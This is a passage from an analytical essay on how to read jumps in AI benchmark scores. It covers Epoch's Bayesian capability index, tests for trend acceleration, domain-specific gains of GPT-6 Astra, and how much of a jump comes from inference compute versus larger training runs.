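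In November 2026 Epoch replaced the method it uses to calculate the index. The old method found the single best-fitting set of values and estimated the error by refitting on resampled scores. The new one is Bayesian and produces a joint distribution of plausible values for all models and benchmarks. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026), this gives better-justified error estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, an analyst can count how often one model ranks above another across the plausible fits, which is more informative than checking whether their error bars overlap.

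The revised fit also lets the noise shrink near 0% and 100%, in proportion to √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Under that rule, going from 50% to 95% widens the uncertainty about 2.3-fold instead of fivefold. But the rule makes scores very close to 100% more influential, and the formula cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. They could, because on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% places a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% places it 22 points above. Other benchmarks pull the estimate back, but fewer of them do so for a model with several perfect scores.

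A large enough jump could keep a model off the index. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustments, such as for guessing. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every test would have no ECI until someone built harder tests.

### Testing for a break in the trend

With models on one scale, an analyst can plot capability against release date and check whether a straight line fits the points or whether progress sped up at some date. A line with a bend will always fit at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable numbers, a second slope and the date of the bend. Statisticians therefore penalize the extra numbers. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common way to set the penalty, a bent line fitted to 20 models is preferred only if it cuts the total squared error by about a quarter or more.

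An analyst who tries every possible date for the bend is more likely to find a convincing break by chance. It is safer to fix the date in advance for an independent reason, such as the release of a new kind of model, though people usually pick that reason after seeing what happened.

A more demanding test is to fit each candidate curve to models released before a certain date and measure its error in predicting the later ones. A curve that only fits the noise in the early data will predict badly.

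Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied this method to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML results. For each measure, it compared eight curves relating capability (*y*) to time in years (*t*).

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One line | *a* + *bt* | constant pace |
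| Reasoning split | two separate lines | reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Bent line | one line or two joined segments | the pace may change once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | mild acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b e*^(*ct*) | the pace itself grows exponentially |
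| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | capability becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch first fitted the curves to early data, ending in June 2024 for the ECI, and predicted everything after it. It then added one observation and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three leading developers. One version drew straight lines between successive records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

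Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best curve was the reasoning split, which has a one-off rise for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. Epoch tested the stability of the ranking by dropping observations and checking whether another curve came first. For any one measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the split, so the study supports a speed-up but doesn't settle whether progress is now on a faster straight line or still accelerating. The difference matters a great deal for long-range forecasts, since one of the eight curves goes to infinity.

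The split also had an advantage in this comparison because it used a label for which later models were reasoning models, and Epoch chose that label when everyone already knew that reasoning models mattered.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike in the tasks developers have recently trained for. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

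### What the acceleration does and does not reveal

Epoch AI updated the ECI result with data to September 1, 2026. The best reasoning models had improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models before them. The trend line for reasoning models began nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken roughly nine months.

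These slopes come from 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning ones, and the two groups' release dates hardly overlap. Epoch treated every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, as a reasoning model. The label therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of being more recent, and the faster slope includes the effect of anything else that changed, such as bigger budgets, better data or AI help with research.

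Models released during the overlap make a fairer comparison. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had an ECI of 133. DeepSeek-R1, which the company built on the same base model and released less than a month later, had an ECI of 140. Neither the time between releases nor a larger pretraining run can account for that difference. It supports the idea that reasoning training caused the initial rise, but it does much less to explain why progress remained fast for the next two years.

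Even the initial rise has several possible causes. Within a few months, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, models began writing out long chains of reasoning, and the compute used for each answer rose. Epoch groups these changes under the label "reasoning." Because they arrived at nearly the same time and in the same models, an analysis of dates and scores can't separate their effects.

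Analysts also disagree about whether the change came before reasoning models. METR noticed in 2025 that its time horizon had grown faster for models released since 2024. When analysts fit a bent line to METR's data, the bend falls in the first months of 2024, well before o1-preview. Leaving out a random fifth of the models usually moves the bend by no more than a few months. If that date is right, several models without long reasoning were already on the faster trend. Some people suggest that developers had already begun using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and point to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming when it appeared in June 2024.

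The early date may come from the choice of curve. A bent line can change slope but can't jump, so if capability jumps and then grows faster, the fitted line has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level. For example, Epoch's ECI line for reasoning models, extended backward, crosses the line for non-reasoning models in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A bent line that followed both would bend there, even if nothing happened that month.

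The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about a point below the non-reasoning trend on the ECI, so its score is not evidence of an early acceleration in general capability. The model may still have been ahead in programming, which counts for much more in METR's measure than in the ECI. The separate lines seem to fit the data better, but METR has too few models from 2024 to rule out an earlier change in software skills.

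### Breadth as evidence

The range of tasks on which a model improves is a clue to how its developer improved it. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which developers can supply most easily where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and code. A gain confined to those subjects therefore suggests targeted training. Pretraining a bigger network on more text tends to help with nearly everything, including recall of obscure facts, so a gain that extends to factual recall is more consistent with a larger pretraining run.

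GPT-6 Astra is a good test of this reasoning because its gains were uneven. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts its ECI at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's reasoning line, extended to early September, predicts a frontier model at about 165, with a 90% range from 162 to 171, so Astra did not break the trend by this measure. A model would have to be almost five months ahead of the trend to score above that range.

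The domain scores are further apart. Astra has a record Math-ECI of 170, but its SWE-ECI (for software engineering) is 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch computes these scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and refitting the model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. A Math-ECI of 170 means that Astra does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Domain scores can reveal a one-off jump, but they cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than programming over the years, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

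OpenAI's published launch results allow a more detailed check. In the ECI formula, *α*(*C* − *D*) equals the log-odds of the score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Subtracting the old model's log-odds from the new model's on the same benchmark removes the difficulty *D* and leaves the slope *α* times the gain in capability *C*.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
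| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| SRE-Bench | reverse-engineering software | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
| AutomationBench | business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% | 0.3 |
| BrowseComp | finding facts on the web | 90.4% | 91.5% | 0.1 |
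| DeepSWE | software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |
| LifeSciBench | life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.0 |

If Astra had simply gained 4 points of general capability, benchmarks with slopes like those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI would show log-odds gains of about 0.3 to 0.8. The actual gains range from almost nothing to more than 2. Some of this spread is noise, especially near 100%, where one extra problem changes the log-odds a lot. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which can add more noise. But such noise would not raise Terminal-Bench Science from 22% to 65% while leaving LifeSciBench where it was.

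Most of the large gains are on tasks whose results a program can check, which suggests targeted training. DeepSWE is an exception, since programs can check software engineering too, yet Astra's gain there is tiny. "Coding" is therefore too broad a category to describe what improved. In a separate test, Artificial Analysis found that Astra beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, but did slightly worse on DeepSWE (68% against 72%).

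Factual recall improved slightly. On AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge, Artificial Analysis found that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's and that its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. The accuracy gain is stronger evidence about pretraining, because post-training can lower the hallucination rate by teaching a model to decline questions instead of guessing, but it is less likely to explain the extra accuracy. The gain is consistent with a somewhat larger or better pretraining run alongside the targeted training, and OpenAI credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the model. But four points on one test cannot establish how much pretraining contributed.

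Combining the scores into one number can hide all of this. On the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index that OpenAI quoted at launch, Astra was level with Sol and more than 4 points behind Fable 5.1. On the revised version a few days later, Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place. The model was the same, but the new mix of tests favored its strengths. An analyst who looked at only one version would have concluded either that Astra was barely an improvement or that it had caught the leader.

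A lower score does not always mean less ability either. Astra scored about 45 points below Sol on GDPval-AA, which compares models on office work and rates them as chess players are rated. Astra also took only 24 steps per task, against Sol's 45, so it may have become worse at the work or just stopped sooner.

### How breadth can mislead

A single change can raise scores on many benchmarks. A harness that preserves a model's notes can help with every long task, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Distillation can also produce gains in many subjects, because a student model can learn from its teacher's answers on any topic. Developers now build practice tasks well beyond mathematics and code, too. OpenAI describes "targeted training for professional environments" in its account of Astra, so a gain in office work is no longer clear evidence that pretraining was the cause.

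It is just as easy to mistake a general improvement for a specialized one. When a model already scores 95% on the broad, older tests, a larger pretraining run can't raise those scores much, so the gain shows up only on the newest benchmarks, which are mostly hard problems in mathematics, programming and computer use. Tests of obscure facts are useful here because models still get many of the questions wrong.

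Counting benchmarks can also make a gain look broader than it is. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 in the current ECI, including two versions of each FrontierMath set and several other tests of mathematics and code. If one skill raises ten related scores, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Developers also choose which results to publish, so the published scores can overstate the breadth of a gain. Epoch reduces this bias by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike.

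Even when a model scores high on all these tests, the tests may leave out much of ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

Besides targeted training, extra inference compute could explain an uneven profile like Astra's. Longer reasoning at answer time helps far more with a proof or a program than with a fact the model never learned, so it raises scores in mathematics and code but leaves recall almost unchanged.

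## How much of the jump comes from more computing at answer time?

If extra inference compute explains part of a jump, the older model should come closer to the new score when given the same amount of compute. Published figures sometimes already rule this explanation out, as with GPT-6 Astra's gain in Artificial Analysis's coding tests, which came with fewer tokens. More often, the new model scores higher and also uses more compute, and the launch announcement gives one score per model without the amount of compute used.

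### Ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to use more computing at answer time is to let the model reason for longer. Developers usually offer this as an effort setting or a cap on reasoning tokens. With more tokens, the model can check intermediate results and abandon an approach that is failing.

A tester can also ask the same question many times and choose among the answers. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that is right 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one right answer in 20 attempts. This raises the score only if the tester has a way to pick out the right answer. In programming or formal mathematics, software can run the tests or check the proof. Elsewhere the tester can submit the most common answer, which works well if the wrong answers differ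 from one another. But if the right answer turns up 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, taking more samples makes the tester more likely to submit a wrong answer.

An agent, a model that works with tools over many steps, can use more compute by taking more steps. For example, it can run a program, read the error message and try again. Several agents can also divide a task or check each other's work, which multiplies the number of tokens again.

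The same total running time can produce different scores depending on how the tester divides it. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed research team, uses 134 long tasks, from software engineering to theorem proving, scored from 0 to 100. On 17 of them, the team compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with six separate 2-hour runs, each starting from scratch. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1. In the continuous run, the agent built on what it found in earlier hours, so its progress did not come only from having more chances to get lucky.

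The gain from extra computing also depends on whether the model is told if its answers are right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per task. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, later submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even without feedback, the study gave credit if any submission was correct, which is more generous than marking only the final answer.

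### Reading two curves

The main test is to run both models at several levels of inference compute and plot the scores. Analysts usually use a logarithmic compute axis because, over a wide range, each tenfold increase tends to add about the same number of points. If the new model's result lies on the old model's curve, the gain came from using more inference compute. If the new model's curve is higher, the model itself is better, because of a better method, better data or a larger training run.

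Suppose the old model scores 40% with 10,000 tokens per question and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The new model scores 65% with 1 million tokens. The launch chart shows a 25-point jump, but the old model would have scored 60% with 1 million tokens. The extra tokens therefore account for 20 points, and the better model accounts for the other 5.

Then the tester runs the new model with 10,000 tokens, and it scores 50%.

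| | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | Gain from tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| New model | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Gain from model | 10 points | 5 points | |

The new model's advantage is 10 points at the small token budget and 5 at the large one, and both measurements are correct. An analyst who switches the model first and then raises the budget will credit 10 points to the model and 15 to the extra tokens. Raising the budget first gives 5 points to the model and 20 to the tokens. The same problem arose when dividing Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score between model and harness. Averaging the two orders gives 7.5 points to the model and 17.5 to the tokens. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It doesn't depend on the order, but it is still a convention, and the result changes if the tester picks different budgets.

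The chart can also be read horizontally, by comparing how many tokens each model needs to reach the same score. The new model needs 10,000 tokens to reach 50% and the old one needs 100,000, so the new model is 10 times as efficient at that level. To reach 65%, the new model needs 1 million tokens and the old one would need about 3.2 million, so the new model is only about three times as efficient there. The 3.2 million estimate relies on extending the old model's curve past the tested range. If that curve flattens at 62%, the old model would not reach 65% with any number of tokens.

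*EdgeBench* reports all four scores for a real pair of models, measuring compute in hours of work instead of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 29.7 points after 2 hours and 39.3 after 12, while GPT-5.5 averaged 36.8 and 48.4. Both ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with the same memory settings. A careless comparison of the older model after 2 hours with the newer one after 12 would show a jump of 18.7 points. The split between model and running time depends on which is changed first, and averaging the two orders attributes 8.1 points to the better model and 10.6 to the longer run.

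GPT-5.5's lead also grew with time, from 7.1 points to 9.1, and GPT-5.5 reached in 2 hours a level that took GPT-5.4 slightly more than 6 hours. Part of the later gap may be because GPT-5.4's service became less available in the second half of the experiment.

### The case of o3

OpenAI's o3 produced the best-known jump of this kind in December 2024. Earlier that year, GPT-4o had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two results for a preview version of o3 on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much compute.

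The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion, but both averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample. The model apparently reasoned for about as long each time, and OpenAI used the extra compute to draw more samples. This added 11.8 points, or about 5 for each tenfold increase in tokens.

At that rate, extra samples could explain only a small part of the 70-point gap between GPT-4o and the cheaper o3 run. But each sample already used 56,000 tokens of reasoning, which is a lot of inference compute, and the slope does not measure how much that reasoning raised the score. ARC Prize asserted that no amount of compute would have got GPT-4 to such a score. This is plausible, since years of scaling up had barely raised GPT models' scores on these puzzles, but the announcement reports no run of an older model at a comparable budget. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75%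 of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse than the December version, scoring 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). It was a different model that could process images, had less inference compute available, was tuned for products, and had no direct training on ARC puzzles. Because all of these changed together, we can't tell from the drop how much of the earlier score came from compute.

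At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because faster answers were more often right and the missing puzzles tended to be harder. The score on all 100 puzzles could have been anywhere from about 30%, if every missing answer was wrong, to about 93%, if every one would have been right. A time limit that cuts off long answers also caps inference compute, and it does the most harm at the settings that use the most compute.

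### How much a larger budget can explain

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls for evaluators to publish curves of performance against test-time compute, or inference compute. He argues that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety, especially now that long reasoning and teams of agents keep raising results. Brown previously worked on poker programs, where planning during play also improved results. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) give another example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by combining a trained network with search during play.

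McFadyen and colleagues measured such curves for three successive versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, using the same harness and token limits. They compared the usual budget in published tests with a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
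| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the size of the budget increase. It shows that Terminal-Bench's gain looks small only because its budget increased so little. All six models were still improving there when they ran out of tokens. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times as large barely raised scores, so extra tokens are a poor explanation for a jump there. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

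The study also divided newer models' advantage over older ones at equal budgets into reach (the share of tasks a model can solve in at least two runs), efficiency (the output tokens needed for a solution) and reliability (how often a run succeeds on a task within reach). Reach improved with each generation on all six benchmarks in this analysis, including a set of hacking challenges. Reliability improved on five and efficiency on four. Much of the newer models' advantage therefore lay in tasks that older models rarely or never solved, even with millions of tokens. A tester who stops both an older and a newer model early will miss part of this advantage.

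AISI had found a similar pattern in cybersecurity. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far more tokens than usual. Models released in November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the normal size, while older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

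A low cap can therefore hide a jump, and raising the cap between two tests can produce one. In a separate set of tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons. It acknowledges that this understates what they can do, but without the cap the latest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that the choice of cap even affects how fast the frontier appears to move.

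*EdgeBench* follows agents for longer than most studies. For five models, it fitted the average score on all 134 tasks to the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time since the agent started, *S*max is the ceiling the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and *β* sets how steeply it climbs. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time. It fitted the 12-hour results almost perfectly, and it also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks with four models and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks with two models. When the team used only the first 6.5 hours to predict the rest of a 12-hour run, the typical error was less than 1 point.

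A curve like this lets an analyst compare models at times that nobody measured, but the close fit is less impressive than it looks. The score at each moment is the best so far, so it never falls. Averaging over many tasks also smooths out the long plateaus and sudden jumps that single tasks often show. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. Curves that agree over 12 hours can level off at different heights, so an estimate of *S*max is much less certain than a prediction for the next few hours.

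The team also measured how many points models gained in their first two hours on 18 tasks where their first attempts had scored about the same. That gain grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The similar starting scores make it less likely that the newer models just had more knowledge at the outset. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best, though these models did not consistently submit more answers.

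### Tokens, time, operations or money

In a July note, METR (2026) treats a score as a function of the money, time or tokens used. Two models with equal budgets on one of these measures may have very different budgets on another.

Two models can process the same number of tokens with different amounts of computing. A Transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses, so a new model that uses three times as many weights as the old one does about three times as much computing at the same token budget. On a chart with tokens on the axis, the benefit of that extra computing will look like the result of a better model. Token totals also differ in which tokens they include. An agent may reread its whole history at every step, so a total that includes input tokens can be many times larger than the number of tokens the model wrote.

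Counting operations (FLOP) would solve the first problem and is the right measure for an engineer who wants to separate the effect of more computing from that of a better method. Developers know how many weights their models use per token, but most leading companies keep the number secret. Outsiders also cannot always tell whether a single visible answer came from several hidden attempts.

How long a model takes depends heavily on how the provider runs it. The larger o3 run used 172 times as much compute as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long per puzzle (13.8 minutes versus 1.3), presumably because many samples ran in parallel. Similarly, if OpenAI served GPT-5.5 faster than GPT-5.4, the newer model did more work per hour, and some of its lead on *EdgeBench* reflects speed.

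Users care about cost, which reflects model size and token count but also depends on hardware costs and the seller's profit. ARC Prize had to estimate o3's cost before OpenAI had set a price, and has since revised its figures twice, to $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, although the number of tokens has not changed.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate efficiency from these other influences on price. They calculated the price of running a benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the cheapest available price per token, for dates between April 2024 and October 2025. For each benchmark they then fitted

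log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · logit(score) + *β*₂*t* + error,

where *t* is the date and the logit is the log-odds of the score. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the rate at which the price falls for models with the same score. The main analysis left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

On that basis, the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, the science test, and about 12-fold on a set of mock AIME problems. The researchers then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Competition should keep the price of hosting these close to its cost, so falling profit margins should matter less. For these models, the price fell about 4.6-fold a year on both tests. Finally, the researchers allowed for hardware, which gets about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance. They attribute the remaining gain, a little more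 than 3-fold a year, to better algorithms.

The estimate is rough, with 90% intervals of about 1.5 to 7 on the science test and 1.4 to 8 on the mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified, there was so little data that the interval included the possibility of no progress. The estimate also depends on leaving out models that offered poor value. With all open-weight models included, the science result falls to 0.85, which would mean that efficiency had got slightly worse. The restriction is reasonable because buyers tend to choose the best-value models, but it means the estimate measures progress only among those models.

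The same amount of money buys different amounts of computing at different dates. In the worked example, where a tenfold increase in computing is worth 10 points, a year of cheaper hardware would add about 1.5 points to the new model's score. A price cut could add more without any change to the model.

Even a correct measure of spending can mislead if the tasks get bigger, since people also charge more for longer work. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, raises this point in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* against the view that extra inference compute drives most recent progress. Suppose a human expert earns $60 an hour, an old model can do one-hour tasks for $3, and a new one can do eight-hour tasks for $24. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but both models cost 5% as much as the person. Redwood Research would count this as greater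 capability and reserve the term "inference scaling" for gains that bring the model's cost closer to the human's. Its charts use invented data, and it only suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise in relative cost.

The objection matters most for forecasts, because gains at a constant fraction of human cost can continue for longer. The equal-budget test still works on a benchmark with fixed tasks. But a rise in average token use is weak evidence by itself that the extra tokens caused the jump, because the new model may be finishing long tasks that the old one stopped partway through.

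### When training teaches a model to use its budget

Comparing the two models at an equal token budget assumes that the old model could have used the larger budget, which is doubtful if it had no reasoning training. If it couldn't, the new method and the extra tokens produced the gain together.

Epoch AI attributed the gain equally to reasoning training and longer thinking. It noted, however, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking switched off, so the share credited to training included some extra inference compute.

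In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared the older and newer models at the same number of output tokens. He plotted the newer model's score against its output tokens, extended the trend down to the number the older model used, and measured the gap between the two scores there.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
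|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These figures count the model change first and the larger token budget second. Reversing the order requires the older model's score with up to 30 times as many tokens, which nobody has measured. If the older model would have gained nothing from the extra tokens, the reverse order credits all 34 points on MATH to training. Averaging the two orders then gives 20 points to training and 14 to longer reasoning, which lowers longer reasoning's share from 82% to 41%. If the older model would have gained 10 points, the average is 15 points for training and 19 for longer reasoning. Ord's conclusion that most of the gain came from inference compute therefore depends on the order he chose, at least as a claim about causes. It is much stronger as a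 claim about cost, because longer reasoning costs the same whatever made it useful.

It is more informative to report the joint effect separately:

total gain = model change at the old budget + larger budget for the old model + joint effect.

If the older model would have gained nothing from the extra tokens, the 34-point jump on MATH consists of 6 points from the new method alone, 0 from the extra tokens alone, and 28 from using the two together. Those 28 points can't be meaningfully divided between the method and the tokens, because neither would have produced any of them alone.

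Outsiders can sometimes estimate the missing term by giving the older model more attempts, taking a vote among its answers, or repeatedly prompting it to check its work. These methods use the budget differently from a single long chain of reasoning, so a poor result doesn't prove that the older model couldn't have benefited from more computing. A developer can test the model just before and just after reasoning training, at every budget. Ord points out that comparing public releases is a poor substitute, because the newer release also includes other improvements, which exaggerates the direct benefit of reasoning training.

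The problem should shrink when both models can already reason at length. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on *EdgeBench*, switching to the better model at 2 hours accounts for 7.1 of the 18.7 points, giving the old model 10 more hours accounts for 9.6, and the joint effect of the two changes accounts for only 2.0.

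## How much of the jump comes from a larger training run?

If a model still leads when both models use the same inference compute, its lead must come from training. The developer may just have used more compute to train it. Checking this requires knowing the training compute of both models, but companies that sell closed models seldom publish it.

### Estimating undisclosed training compute

When a developer publishes the size of its network and the amount of training text, outsiders can estimate pretraining compute from

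*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights (also called parameters) and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few parts of the network, so *N* includes only the weights used for that token. For example, a model with 1 trillion weights that uses 100 billion of them for each token would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. Using the total number of weights would give an answer ten times too high.

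For most leading models *N* and *D* are secret, so outsiders start from the hardware instead:

*C* = number of chips × peak speed × duration × utilization.

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips.

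For GPT-6 Astra, two of the four quantities are roughly public, the number of chips and their speed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" (the chips that do most AI training). He declined to discuss internal details when asked whether Astra came from a new pretraining run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports, paraphrasing the company, that this was OpenAI's largest-ever training run and took place at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Huang, the head of Nvidia, identifying the hardware as Grace Blackwell. Each of these chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers.

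Duration and utilization remain unknown. A short run at low utilization and a long run at high utilization give

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 per second × 60 days × 25% ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations,

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 per second × 180 days × 45% ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 operations.

Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but their totals differ more than fivefold, and the true uncertainty is wider. The chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for part of their training. The figure of "more than 100,000" chips has no upper limit, and OpenAI may not have used all of them throughout the run. Utilization also depends on the kind of training. In a comparison of companies' research spending with the cost of their final runs, Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining and only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, which uses the chips less efficiently because the model spends much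 of its time generating answers.

The known dates narrow the length of the training run a little. Astra's training data extends to April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on September 3. If pretraining started only after OpenAI had collected all the data, training and safety testing took at most about five months combined, which rules out a 180-day run. But developers can add newer text late in a run, so training could have started much earlier, though Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

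Even at the higher estimate, Astra could be OpenAI's largest training run and still fall short of the growth between earlier GPT generations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each generation used to take roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern. Another step of that size would put GPT-6 at 10^29, almost 60 times the higher estimate for Astra.

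### Price and speed as signs of size

A high price or slow output is some evidence that a model is large, because a bigger network needs more operations per token and the chips have to read more weights from memory. Outsiders often infer size this way, but *Inference economics of language models* shows why price and speed are only a rough guide.

A provider normally answers many users in one batch, so it reads the weights from memory once for all of them. A bigger batch lowers the cost of each token but makes each user wait longer. A network of a given size can therefore be offered at a range of combinations of price and speed. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates this range for two of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models and compares it with market prices. Providers appeared to charge less than twice what it would cost to rent the chips.

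That result is little help with closed models. Competition keeps the price of hosting Llama near cost, but the only seller of a closed model can charge whatever customers will pay. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, and offers a fast mode with up to twice the speed at twice the price. Both modes use the same model, but you would think the fast one was larger if you judged by price and smaller if you judged by speed.

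Even an exact model size would not be enough to calculate training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. Developers often train a fairly small model on an enormous amount of text because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model can take more compute to train than a larger one trained on less text.

### Factual recall as a measure of size

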